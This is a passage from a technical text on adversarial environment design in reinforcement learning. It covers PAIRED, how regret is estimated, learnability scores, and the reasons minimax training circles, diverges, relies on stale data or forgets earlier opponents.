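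A minimax adversary gets its highest reward when the agent earns nothing, so it can't increase its reward by switching from impossible tasks to solvable ones. When Dennis and colleagues trained agents this way, the agents didn't learn to solve longer mazes than agents trained on random levels did. Training a population of adversaries and agents didn't help either.

### PAIRED: a second agent to measure what is possible

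Calculating regret requires the best possible return, which is usually unknown for a new level. Dennis's team therefore trained a second agent, the antagonist, to estimate it. The first agent, the protagonist, is the one they actually want to train. They called the method Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED).

The adversary builds a level and both agents play it several times. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return:

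$$\widehat{\text{Regret}}(\theta) = \max_{\tau^A} G(\tau^A) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau^P}\big[G(\tau^P)\big],$$

where $\tau^A$ and $\tau^P$ are the two agents' attempts. If the antagonist earns 0, 0.8, 0 and 0.6 in four attempts and the protagonist earns 0.4, 0, 0 and 0, the estimate is $0.8 - 0.1 = 0.7$. Using the antagonist's best attempt makes sense because the antagonist is still learning, and its average would understate what is possible.

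Each round of training then makes three updates:

1. The protagonist learns to lower the regret. With the antagonist's results fixed, this means raising its own return.
2. The antagonist learns to raise the regret, which likewise means raising its own return.
3. The adversary learns to build levels with higher regret.

The adversary and the antagonist are therefore on the same side. If the adversary seals the exit, both agents earn 0 and so does the adversary. To earn more, it has to build a level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't.

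Regret can also make the levels gradually harder. In these mazes, an agent that reaches the goal after $M$ steps gets a reward of $1 - 0.9M/T$, where $T$ is the time limit. With a limit of 250 steps, solving a maze in ten steps gives a reward of 0.964, and solving one in a hundred steps gives 0.64. If the protagonist fails both mazes and the antagonist solves both as fast as possible, the short maze has the higher regret. Once the protagonist has mastered the short maze, the adversary has to build a harder one. Jaques and Dennis describe the result as a search for the easiest level that the protagonist can't yet solve.

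But the regret estimate depends on how capable the antagonist is. If neither agent can solve a maze, the estimated regret is 0 even when the maze has a solution. Impossible levels also earn the adversary no reward, so if nearly all its early levels are impossible, it gets no useful signal for finding possible ones. Dennis and colleagues seem to have had this problem with a different design, in which the adversary went through the grid cell by cell and chose what to put in each one. Its agents learned to solve mazes with paths of only about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the design they kept. They suspect that the untrained adversary mostly produced impossible mazes.

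### Three rules for decisions under ignorance

In decision theory, a decision under ignorance is one where the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities aren't. A designer who must train an agent for unknown levels is in this position. Each way of choosing training levels corresponds to a classic rule for such decisions:

| Training levels | Decision rule | Policy it favours | Proposed by |
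|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Insufficient reason | Highest average return, with all levels equally likely | Pierre-Simon Laplace |
| Minimax adversary | Maximin | Highest worst-case return | Abraham Wald |
| Regret adversary | Minimax regret | Lowest worst-case regret | Leonard Savage |

Two small examples show how the rules can give different results. In both, a return of 75 to 100 counts as success and a return of −1 to 0 counts as failure.

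The first example has two levels. Policy A earns 0 in both, while policy B earns 100 in one and −1 in the other. Maximin selects A because its worst result is 0 rather than −1, even though A never succeeds. Minimax regret selects B because B's regret is at most 1, while A's is as high as 100.

In the second example, policy C earns 75 in each of five levels. Five other policies each earn 100 in four levels and 0 in the fifth, with a different bad level for each policy. Each of these averages 80, so it ranks above C under the rule of insufficient reason, although C is the only policy that succeeds in every level. C's regret is 25 in every level, while each of the others has a regret of 100 in its bad level, so C ranks above them under minimax regret.

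Dennis and colleagues' first theorem generalises these examples. It assumes that every return is either a success or a failure, and that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread within either group. It also assumes that some policy succeeds in every level where success is possible. Minimax regret then chooses such a policy.

In the proof, a policy that succeeds on every solvable level always gets a result in the same group as the best available result, so its regret is smaller than the gap. A policy that fails a solvable level has a regret at least as large as the gap, so it can't have the lowest worst-case regret.

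The theorem doesn't hold for policies that randomise. In the second example, an agent could pick one of the five risky policies at random for each episode. Its average return would be 80 in every level and its regret would be 20, compared with 25 for C. This mixture would therefore be better than C under minimax regret, even though the mixture fails one time in five.

### What equilibrium would guarantee

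The second theorem concerns PAIRED itself. If the protagonist, antagonist and adversary are in a Nash equilibrium, and the antagonist and adversary jointly play a best response to the protagonist, then the protagonist's policy has the lowest possible worst-case regret. The proof treats the antagonist and adversary as one player, which makes the game two-player and zero-sum, and then applies the minimax theorem.

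The joint best response is an extra condition, because a Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from one player changing alone. Suppose one level is easy and another has a locked door that neither agent has learned to open. The adversary always picks the easy level, which both agents solve, so the regret is 0. If the adversary switches to the locked level, both agents fail and the regret is still 0. If the antagonist learns to open the door, the regret stays at 0 because the adversary never picks that level. No player gains by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though the protagonist would fail a solvable level.

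Without the joint condition, Dennis's team could prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level. The protagonist could always copy the antagonist, so regret at equilibrium can't be above zero. This guarantee is weak if the antagonist performs poorly. The team also tested two variants that gave the antagonist's role to whichever agent was doing best, so that no fixed antagonist could coordinate with the adversary. Both did worse than the original method in the mazes.

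Neither theorem shows that training reaches an equilibrium, and Monette and colleagues think PAIRED's neural networks are unlikely to reach one. We therefore have to judge from the experiments whether PAIRED works.

### Mazes and a hopping robot

The main test used mazes with 13 by 13 free cells. The adversary placed the agent, the goal and up to 50 walls, and the agent saw only a small area in front of it. Dennis and colleagues then tested the trained protagonist, without further training, on mazes that people had designed. The table shows how often it reached the goal in the two hardest mazes.

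| Training levels | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Minimax adversary | 10% | 0% |
| Random | 0% | 0% |

PAIRED did best in both, but it still failed most of the time. Each figure comes from five training runs with ten attempts each, so 18 per cent means nine successes in 50. Attempts by the same trained agent are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than 50 independent attempts would provide. The researchers also chose the training settings partly using validation levels that included a different labyrinth and maze.

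They also tested PAIRED on the MuJoCo hopper, the simulated one-legged robot from the RARL experiments. The adversary applied twisting forces to the robot's joints. Its strength rose from a tenth of the agent's to equal the agent's over the first 300 training iterations, then stayed there. At full strength, the minimax adversary drove the agent's reward to zero for the rest of training. The PAIRED adversary had to leave the task solvable for the antagonist, which faced the same forces, and the protagonist kept learning. The protagonist also did better when the robot's mass and friction changed.

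Unlike in RARL, the minimax adversary here had no carefully tuned limit on its force. The result therefore shows that regret can replace such a limit, but not that PAIRED would beat a well-tuned minimax adversary. Later researchers also found PAIRED hard to train on other tasks.

### Estimating regret from one agent

Training a second agent takes a lot of compute, so many later methods estimate regret from the protagonist's own results. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) described two estimates that became standard. Both use the protagonist's value function $V(s)$ as its prediction of the return.

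Positive value loss measures how much better an episode goes than the agent predicted. After each step, one can compare the old prediction with the reward received and the new prediction:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Positive value loss adds up these surprises from each step onwards, replaces negative totals with zero, and averages over the episode:

$$\text{PVL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\max\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{T}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\delta_k,\; 0\Big).$$

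The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much weight later surprises get. If $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, the inner sum is the return the agent went on to receive minus the return it predicted.

Maximum Monte Carlo, or MaxMC, compares the prediction with the highest return the agent has ever earned in that level, $R_{\max}$:

$$\text{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(R_{\max} - V(s_t)\big).$$

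If success on the hard level from the first table gives a return of 0.9 and failure gives 0, an average return of 0.2 means that the agent succeeds in two out of nine attempts. If the agent also correctly predicts 0.2 throughout each episode, MaxMC is $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$, which is the true regret. Positive value loss is 0.7 when the agent succeeds and 0 when it fails, so it averages only about 0.16. Jiang's team warn that positive value loss is a highly biased estimate because it depends on the current policy's returns. MaxMC reduces the bias by using the highest past return on the level, but it can't detect regret in a level the agent has never solved.

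In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested both estimates in a navigation task where a simulated robot senses nearby obstacles with a laser scanner. They collected 2,500 levels, with success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. A good regret estimate should be near zero for levels the robot has mastered, but MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss was somewhat higher for levels the robot sometimes solved, but it was so noisy that many mastered levels scored just as high.

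They suspect that the value function is at fault, because the robot sees too little of the map to predict its return. For example, suppose that success earns a reward of 1 and that easy and hard levels look alike at first, so the robot always predicts 0.6. In a level it always solves, both regret estimates are 0.4, although the true regret is 0. In a level it always fails, positive value loss is 0 and MaxMC is −0.6, although the true regret could be as high as 1. With such predictions, both estimates favour levels the robot already solves over levels it could still learn to solve.

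Other researchers have tried to repair or replace the regret estimates. *TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) splits regret into an error in the estimated value, a difference in immediate reward and a difference in future value, and argues that positive value loss captures only the first. It adds a term that measures how badly a learned model predicts the next state. This should help when the agent has not learned how a level works, but the term can also be large because the next state is random. *PACE* (2026) points out that estimates based on complete returns avoid errors in the value function but are noisy and require a lot of computation. It proposes scoring a level by how much training on it changes the agent's parameters.

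Rutherford's team also checked whether regret was a poor target. They scored levels by the agent's failure rate, which is close to the true regret if every level is solvable. The resulting agent was as robust as their best one when they allowed only solvable levels, but it performed poorly when they allowed all levels, because impossible levels have the highest failure rate. If the solvable levels can't be identified, a regret adversary can end up choosing impossible levels, as a minimax adversary does.

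### Regret that training can't reduce

Even exact regret can mislead the adversary. The best possible return in a level is what a policy made for that level would earn, but the agent may not be able to tell which level it is in. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with T-shaped mazes. The goal is at the left or right end of the T, and the agent can't see which. It earns 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one.

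A policy made for either of these mazes would earn 1 in it. An agent that always turns left earns 1 in one maze and −1 in the other, so its worst-case regret is 2. An agent that chooses at random averages 0 in both, so its regret is 1 in each. No policy has a lower worst-case regret, so this regret of 1 is irreducible.

Suppose the adversary can also build ordinary mazes, which give a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal. Regret in these mazes is at most 0.9, even for an agent that never reaches the goal. The adversary therefore keeps building T-mazes, where the regret is 1, and the agent never practises on the ordinary ones. Beukman's team call this regret stagnation. Any agent that guesses at random in the T-mazes has the lowest possible worst-case regret, even if it solves none of the ordinary mazes.

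Their remedy is to solve a series of games instead of one:

1. Find the policy with the lowest worst-case regret, and note which levels the adversary uses.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in those levels, and remove the levels from the adversary's choices.
3. Find the lowest worst-case regret over the remaining levels, changing the agent's behaviour only in situations that haven't been fixed.
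4. Repeat until the adversary has used every level.

In the example, the first game fixes the agent's policy in the T-mazes, which is to guess at random, and the second trains the agent on ordinary mazes. Beukman's team proved that each round keeps the overall worst-case regret as low as possible and never raises the worst-case regret on the remaining levels. They call the result Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, because in every situation that arises the agent acts optimally under some consistent belief about which level it is in. The proofs assume finitely many levels and an exact equilibrium in every game.

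The practical algorithm, ReMiDi, uses a few rounds of fixed length and doesn't check for equilibrium. The baseline was a standard method that stores random levels with high regret and trains the agent on them. When T-mazes were available, the baseline trained almost entirely on those and did poorly on ordinary test mazes, while ReMiDi did better.

A game with 64 levers shows the problem more clearly. One lever is correct, and the adversary decides whether the agent can see which. The reward is 1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one when the answer is visible, and 10 or −10 when it is hidden. Guessing randomly when the answer is hidden earns about −9.7 on average, so the regret is about 19.7, compared with at most 2 when the answer is visible. The standard method trained its agent almost only on hidden answers, and the agent then failed even when it could see the correct lever. ReMiDi's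 agent always chose correctly when the answer was visible and did no worse than the standard agent when it was hidden.

Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to have a lot of irreducible regret, and they acknowledge that such regret had rarely been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. In many of those, one policy can do well in every level, so none of the regret is irreducible. They also think inaccurate regret estimates may have hidden the problem. If so, better estimates could make it worse.

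### Choosing levels the agent can learn from

Rutherford's team propose a score that doesn't use the best possible return at all. If the agent solves a level with probability $p$, the level's learnability is

$$p(1-p).$$

The score is 0 for a level the agent never solves or always solves, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the agent solves it half the time. It therefore rules out impossible levels without a second agent or any knowledge of which levels are solvable. One can read $p$ as the chance of a successful attempt to learn from and $1-p$ as the room left for improvement. The score is also the variance of a result that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and it matches the slope in the earlier single-weight example.

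Learnability and regret differ most on levels the agent always fails. If such a level is solvable and success gives a reward of 1, its regret is 1, the highest possible, but its learnability is 0. This is because learnability estimates how much the agent can gain from practicing the level now, whereas regret measures how much it could eventually gain.

Positive value loss would equal the learnability score if success earned a reward of 1 and the agent correctly predicted its success rate $p$ throughout every episode. The agent would then beat its prediction by $1-p$ in a fraction $p$ of its attempts. But learnability uses the measured success rate, so errors in the value function don't affect it.

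Rutherford and colleagues use the score in a simple algorithm called Sampling for Learnability, which regularly tests the agent on thousands of random levels and trains it on those with the highest scores. The levels the algorithm kept had an average learnability of 0.22. Levels that two other methods kept using regret estimates averaged 0.01 to 0.02, which means that the agent solved nearly all of them either almost always or almost never. On average it solved them 84 to 97 per cent of the time, so most of its practice was on levels it had already mastered.

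The score requires many extra test episodes and applies only when the result is either success or failure in a deterministic environment. Monette and colleagues extended it to other returns by multiplying the returns' standard deviation by a factor that favours levels of average difficulty. They added this factor because, in several environments, returns also varied a lot in levels where the agent did very badly.

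Learnability doesn't solve the T-maze problem either. An agent that guesses at random succeeds half the time, so each T-maze gets the maximum score of 0.25 even though the agent has nothing left to learn.

The game is also no longer zero-sum when the adversary maximizes learnability instead of regret. The best possible return in a level doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so every point the agent gains lowers its regret by one point. With learnability, both sides can gain at once. For example, if the agent's success rate in a level rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the adversary's score rises from 0.16 to 0.25. The minimax theorem therefore no longer applies, and an equilibrium no longer guarantees the lowest worst-case regret. An agent could fail a solvable level every time, and the adversary would have no reason to choose that level because its learnability would be 0. Monette's team proved that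 their training method converges for regret, but could not prove this for learnability.

In their experiments, neither regret nor learnability was the better score everywhere. In the Minigrid mazes, where they could calculate regret exactly, training on regret gave by far the best results on the solvable levels where the agent did worst. In XLand-Minigrid, a harder set of grid tasks with changing rules and goals, their method beat earlier ones only when it used learnability.

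## Why does training often fail to settle?

When an agent and an adversary train together, both can keep changing without either improving. Zhang and colleagues saw an erratic learning curve when they paired their maze generator with a DQN that was still learning. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* reports experiments in which the returns of older methods often fluctuated or rose more slowly as their adversaries grew stronger.

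Training can fail to settle for three separate reasons. The two sides may circle the equilibrium instead of approaching it. One side may have no best response, so its training diverges. Or a side may learn from estimates and stored data that describe an earlier version of its opponent. Circling and divergence happen even with exact gradients, so more data wouldn't prevent them. Out-of-date estimates arise because each side has to learn values from samples, usually with a neural network.

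### Circling the equilibrium

Take the objective $xy$, which one side minimises by choosing $x$ and the other maximises by choosing $y$. The equilibrium is $x = y = 0$, where neither side can change the product alone. The slope is $y$ in the $x$ direction and $x$ in the $y$ direction, so if both sides take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same moment,

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_t .$$

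Squaring both equations and adding them cancels the cross terms and leaves

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1+\eta^2)\,(x_t^2 + y_t^2).$$

Every step therefore multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. At $\eta = 0.1$, the distance grows by half a per cent per step and by about 64 per cent in 100 steps. Each step is at right angles to the line from the equilibrium to the current point, so the pair spirals slowly outwards around the equilibrium. Reducing $\eta$ to 0.01 slows the drift to 3 per cent per turn, with each turn taking about 630 steps, but the pair still moves away from the equilibrium.

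The two-route game has the same structure. Write the agent's probability of going left as $p = 1/2 + u$ and the environment's probability of blocking left as $q = 1/2 + v$. The expected return becomes

$$J = \tfrac12 - 2uv .$$

Suppose the agent starts by favouring the left route. The environment blocks left more often, and the agent shifts towards the right as long as the environment blocks left more than half the time. By the time the environment returns to an even split, the agent strongly favours the right route, so the environment starts to block right more often and the cycle continues on the other side.

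Gidel, Berard and colleagues use the objective $xy$ to explain why generative adversarial networks oscillate in training (*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, 2018). They point out that the oscillation also appears with exact gradients, so random sampling isn't the cause.

The sides can also take turns, as they do in RARL. The maximiser then responds to the minimiser's new position:

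$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_{t+1} .$$

This small change stops the outward drift. The quantity $x^2 + y^2 - \eta xy$ now stays constant, which confines the pair to an ellipse. At $\eta = 0.1$ the distance from the equilibrium stays within about 5 per cent of its starting value, but the pair doesn't approach the equilibrium. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) extends the comparison to objectives $x^\top B y$ with many variables. Simultaneous updates diverge there at every constant step size, while alternating updates stay bounded if the step is small enough.

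Alternating updates circle the equilibrium, so their average lies near it. Gidel and colleagues prove that the error of this average shrinks in proportion to $1/(\eta t)$ after $t$ steps with step size $\eta$. Averaging doesn't make simultaneous updates converge, because they spiral outward faster than averaging can cancel the growth.

In games where each side chooses probabilities over its actions, the values stay bounded, so the average of simultaneous updates also converges, but more slowly than the average of alternating updates. Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, measure the error as the total that the two sides could gain by switching to best responses. If the game has an equilibrium that gives every action a positive probability, the error of the alternating average falls in proportion to $1/T$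 over $T$ steps. For simultaneous updates, the rate appears to be limited to $1/\sqrt{T}$. At that rate, reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many steps, compared with ten times as many for alternating updates.

Averaging works here because the payoff is linear in each side's probabilities, so the swings cancel. More generally, the argument holds only if the objective is convex in the minimiser's variables and concave in the maximiser's.

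In a Markov game, averaging several policies may not produce a policy that earns their average return. Suppose an agent passes the same fork twice in an episode, can't remember its first choice, and earns 1 only if it goes left both times. If it goes left with probability $p$, it earns $p^2$ on average. The policies $p = 1$ and $p = 0$ earn 1 and 0, which averages 1/2, but the averaged policy $p = 1/2$ earns only 1/4. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) warns that averaging may fail altogether when the objective isn't convex-concave. Averaging network weights is even less reliable. Storing all the policies and drawing one at random for each episode does earn the average return, but that average may not be good.

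Some objectives damp the rotation by themselves. If each side is also penalised for its distance from zero, so that the objective is $xy + \tfrac{\mu}{2}(x^2 - y^2)$, a simultaneous step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{(1-\eta\mu)^2 + \eta^2}$. With $\eta$ and $\mu$ both equal to 0.1, the distance shrinks by 39 per cent in 100 steps. Without the penalty, it would grow by 64 per cent. Whether a game spirals in or out depends on how strongly each side's own choice curves the objective compared with how strongly the two choices interact.

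Replacing gradient steps with full best responses doesn't stop the cycling. In the two-route game, the agent would switch from always going left to always going right and back as the environment moved the block. Daskalakis and colleagues cite a 1990 result by Condon that players can cycle forever in simple stochastic games, where only one player acts in each state, if both compute a best response in every round. This can happen even when each player knows the exact value of every action against the current opponent.

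### When a best response does not exist

Rotation keeps the two sides moving, but each side still has a sensible target at every moment. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, found cases where it doesn't. They applied RARL's alternating scheme to a system whose state $x$ is a single number:

$$x_{t+1} = 2.7\,x_t - 0.45\,u_t - 0.15\,w_t .$$

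Left alone, the state grows 2.7-fold at every step. The agent chooses the control $u$ to hold it near zero, and the adversary chooses the disturbance $w$. The cost of each step is

$$x_t^2 + u_t^2 - 2.0736\,w_t^2 .$$

The agent minimises the total cost and the adversary maximises it, so the last term is a price that the adversary pays for pushing. Both sides react in proportion to the state, with $u = -Kx$ and $w = -Lx$, and each has just one number to learn. The state is then multiplied at every step by

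$$m = 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L ,$$

and it dies away only if $m$ lies between −1 and 1. Starting from $x = 1$, the costs form a geometric series with the sum

$$\frac{1 + K^2 - 2.0736\,L^2}{1 - m^2} .$$

The equilibrium is at $K = -5.50$ and $L = 0.88$.

Suppose training starts at $K = -4.6$ and $L = 0$. This controller looks reasonable, since $m = 0.63$ and the state shrinks by more than a third at each step. If the adversary then trains while the agent stays fixed, the total cost rises from 37 at $L = 0$ to 103 at $L = 2$ and 513 at $L = 2.4$. As $L$ approaches 2.47, $m$ approaches 1 and the cost grows without limit. The adversary therefore has no best $L$, and following its gradient takes $L$ past this stability limit. Zhang, Hu and Başar saw this with exact gradients and a step size of $10^{-10}$, so neither noise nor large steps can explain it.

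A simpler attack shows the controller's flaw. If the adversary pushes with a constant force of 1, the state settles at a distance of $0.15/(1-0.63) = 0.41$ from zero. At that distance, the agent loses $(1+4.6^2)\times 0.41^2$, or about 3.6, per step, while the adversary's penalty is 2.07. The adversary therefore has a net gain on every step, which it can increase without limit by pushing harder.

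The robust stability condition rules this out. The controller must be stable without a disturbance, and its amplification of disturbances must be below 1, measured in the units of the cost. From a state of rest, no pattern of pushes can then cost the agent as much as the adversary pays for it. This is the H-infinity bound from control theory, and in the one-number system it reads

$$\frac{0.15\,\sqrt{1+K^2}}{1.44\,\big(1-|2.7+0.45K|\big)} < 1 ,$$

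where 1.44 is the square root of 2.0736. The left side is 1.33 at $K = -4.6$, so the condition fails. It holds for $K$ between about −6.66 and −4.95, whereas the controller is stable without an adversary anywhere between −8.22 and −3.78. Zhang, Hu and Başar prove that the adversary's problem has a finite best value whenever the condition holds, and note that the condition is also almost necessary.

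Starting inside the robust range isn't enough. At $K = -6.6$ the left side of the condition is 0.95, and the adversary duly settles on its best response, $L = -2.56$. Then the agent takes its turn against this fixed adversary. The adversary's payment comes to $2.0736 \times 2.56^2 = 13.6$ times $x^2$, so the cost of each step is

$$(1 + K^2 - 13.6)\,x^2 = (K^2 - 12.6)\,x^2 .$$

| $K$ | Multiplier $m$ | Cost per step | Total cost from $x = 1$ |
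|---|---|---|---|
| −6.6 | −0.65 | $31.0\,x^2$ | 54.1 |
| −5 | 0.07 | $12.4\,x^2$ | 12.5 |
| −4 | 0.52 | $3.4\,x^2$ | 4.6 |
| −3.3 | 0.83 | $-1.7\,x^2$ | −5.5 |
| −3 | 0.97 | $-3.6\,x^2$ | −54 |

Once $K$ rises above −3.55, the cost per step is negative although the system is still stable. The agent now gains from every step in which the state is away from zero, because the adversary's penalty for its pushes is larger than the agent's loss. The gain is larger when the state is larger, so the agent does best by letting the state die away as slowly as possible. Each row of the table is better for the agent than the row above, and the agent's gradient leads towards $K = -2.92$, where $m$ reaches 1 and the total cost falls to minus infinity. Beyond that point the state grows at every step and training can't continue.

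By then the agent depends on the adversary to keep the state from growing. At $K = -3$ without an adversary, the state would grow by a factor of 1.35 per step. The adversary's pushes now happen to oppose the state, which holds the factor below 1. An adversary that was free to respond would stop helping the agent in this way, but this one is frozen until its next turn.

In this example, each side made 100 updates per turn, enough for the adversary to reach its best response. Training from a robustly stable start usually converged when the two sides alternated single updates or updated simultaneously. Other runs with several adversary updates per turn failed despite such a start. More training per turn isn't always safer, which complicates the advice to bring one side close to its optimum before updating the other. Zhang, Hu and Başar proved convergence for a double loop, in which the adversary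 solves its problem fully before the agent takes a single small step.

The example is far simpler than a walking robot. In the published NeurIPS (2020) reviews of the paper, one reviewer remarks that globally linear systems are rare in practice, and another finds the explanation of the second failure very vague. The details also depend on how the objective treats the adversary's force. The agent could gain from a growing state only because the objective penalized the adversary for using force, as it does for Morimoto and Doya's disturber. RARL has no such penalty, but it caps the adversary's force and ends episodes after a fixed time, so no return can become infinite. An adversary can still make a walking robot fall at every attempt, and an agent can still come to rely on the particular behavior of a frozen opponent.

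### Learning from an opponent that has changed

The remaining cause arises when the two sides have to estimate their gradients, because the data they use can be out of date. Many methods, including Q-learning and DDPG, keep a replay buffer, which stores past transitions for the agent to learn from repeatedly. In the two-route game, suppose the environment blocked the left route on 20 per cent of trips while the agent filled half of its buffer, and on 70 per cent while it filled the other half. If the agent tried both routes equally often, its records show the left route open 55 per cent of the time and the right route 45 per cent. The agent therefore rates left as better, although the right route is now open on 70 per cent of trips.

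Each stored transition is still a correct record of what happened, but the opponent may now behave that way more or less often. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore describes replay as more dangerous with several learners than with one. One remedy is to store a "fingerprint" with each transition, such as the training iteration, so that the learner can tell roughly which opponent it came from. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) reports that taking account of changes in the environment when choosing stored transitions improved performance by 11.54 per cent over the best existing replay methods on four MuJoCo tasks with changing conditions. Those tasks test change in general rather than a trained adversary.

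Methods such as TRPO and PPO discard old episodes after each update but keep the critic, the network that predicts returns, from one round to the next. When the adversary changes, the critic's predictions still fit the previous adversary until the critic has trained on enough new episodes. A prediction used only as a baseline does little harm, because its error averages to zero in the policy gradient. Most methods also use predictions in place of rewards that the agent hasn't collected yet, and an outdated prediction used this way can turn the update in the wrong direction.

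Even with a perfect critic, advantage estimates are noisy. The advantage of an action is the amount by which its expected return exceeds the average over all actions. At the equilibrium of the two-route game, both routes have an advantage of zero, but a single trip earns either 0 or 1. A perfect critic predicts 1/2, so each trip makes the chosen route look better or worse by 1/2, and the agent needs about 100 trips to bring the standard error down to 0.05. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, identify this noise as a particular weakness of PPO's usual advantage estimate in competitive games, because the estimate depends on sampled future actions and equilibrium policies in such games often have to act at random. The noise comes purely from sampling and would vanish if the method averaged over the possible actions exactly.

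How accurate critics remain in practice is easier to measure for level replay, where the training levels change with the agent but no generator learns. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) used Kinetix, a large collection of simulated physics puzzles, to compare agents that trained on random levels with agents that replayed levels with high estimated regret. They trained the agents for two billion steps, with five seeds per method. Replay gave higher returns in training, but its critic was worse at ranking situations by the returns that followed. Within the replay runs, the ranking deteriorated most in the largest and most complex levels, where the agent also performed worst. On small levels, extending training to five billion steps lowered the return.

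The comparison doesn't show that the changing levels damaged the critic, because the two groups also saw different levels. In a further experiment, Obando-Ceron and colleagues kept the rule for choosing levels and changed only how the network learned, by limiting the size of its weights and altering how the critic represents returns. Performance improved under three adaptive methods, but also under random levels. At least part of the trouble therefore comes from ordinary weaknesses of neural networks in reinforcement learning, which an adaptive environment may make worse.

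Results with a trained force adversary suggest the same. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *UACER* that the adversary's constant changes destabilise the agent's training. Every five rounds, they tested agents without an adversary on robots with altered properties such as mass and friction, and recorded the average percentage drop in return from one test to the next. Their comparison includes soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method, which they trained without an adversary.

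| Task | SAC, no adversary | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-Swingup Sparse | 60.5 ± 53.8 | 56.4 ± 40.9 |
| Walker-Run | 3.4 ± 1.9 | 3.9 ± 2.1 |
| Hopper-Hop | 33.4 ± 8.7 | 30.2 ± 11.7 |
| Cheetah-Run | 4.5 ± 4.7 | 6.9 ± 2.9 |

The agents without an adversary fluctuated about as much as RARL's. RARL's drops were larger on two tasks and smaller on the other two, and all the differences were well within the reported errors. With five seeds per method, the experiment could easily miss a moderate effect. Agents were also tested only without the adversary, so the results are little evidence about swings in the contest between the two sides. Someone who sees an unstable learning curve in adversarial training can't assume that the adversary is responsible, but can easily check by running the same agent without one.

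### Forgetting earlier opponents

An agent may also lose the ability to beat opponents it has already beaten. Rotation alone can cause this, even with exact gradients. In the two-route game, the agent unlearns its answer to a block on the left and has to relearn it each time it goes round the circle. Neural networks can also forget because they use the same weights in every situation, so learning something new can overwrite what they learned before. Obando-Ceron and colleagues saw similar forgetting without an opponent. They trained agents on small levels, then medium, then small again, and in the last stage the standard agent lost much of what it had gained on medium test levels.

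An agent can forget how to beat other opponents without any sign of it in the usual training curves. In *Territory Paint Wars*, Singh (2026) trained two PPO agents against each other in a game of claiming and locking tiles on a ten-by-ten grid. One agent won 73.5 per cent of its games against a randomly moving opponent after 8,000 episodes, but only 21.6 per cent after 12,000. Its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50 per cent throughout because both agents were changing together.

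Singh describes the outcome as a Nash equilibrium between two overspecialised policies. That can't be right for a game scored only by wins and losses, because an equilibrium policy in a symmetric zero-sum game never loses more than it wins on average against any opponent. The agents also earned points for tiles and locks, so they weren't training purely to win. Singh observed the collapse in a single run. When a random opponent replaced the partner in a fifth of the episodes, the average over ten runs was 77.1 per cent. But the test used the same random opponent, so this result shows that the agents could still beat that opponent, not that they had become robust in general.

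A more general response is to keep old opponents in the training mix. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that training against a uniform mixture of all past policies, known as fictitious self-play, prevents the cycles that ordinary self-play can fall into, but that many of the games are then against opponents too weak to teach the agent anything.

Results from two recent experiments conflict on whether the trade-off is worthwhile. In *ShuttleArena*, Ding (2026) trained agents to play simulated badminton, using five seeds. Agents that trained mostly against recent versions of themselves stopped improving after about three million steps, while those that switched at that point to a broader range of past versions kept improving until five or six million. Ding also played saved versions from one run against one another, with 200 rallies per pairing. Later versions usually but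 not always beat earlier ones, so a policy could be strong against recent opponents but vulnerable to an older style.

*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) found the opposite in a card game. Training against the current policy gave win rates 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points higher than training against saved versions in all three comparisons. The paper suggests that old versions make mistakes the agent can already exploit, so playing them wastes part of a limited training budget. It adds that playing varied opponents might help in longer training, which would fit Ding's result, where the benefit appeared only after the first three million steps.

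In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) looked for forgetting in an agent and an environment adversary. The agent steers two simulated wind turbines so that the front one disturbs the wind less for the one behind. The adversary falsifies the readings of wind speed, wind direction, turbine angle and power. Quick and colleagues compared three ways of training the agent and adversary. In the first, an "arms race", each new agent trains only against the latest adversary. In the second, each new agent trains against all earlier adversaries. In the third, the agent and adversary learn at the same time.

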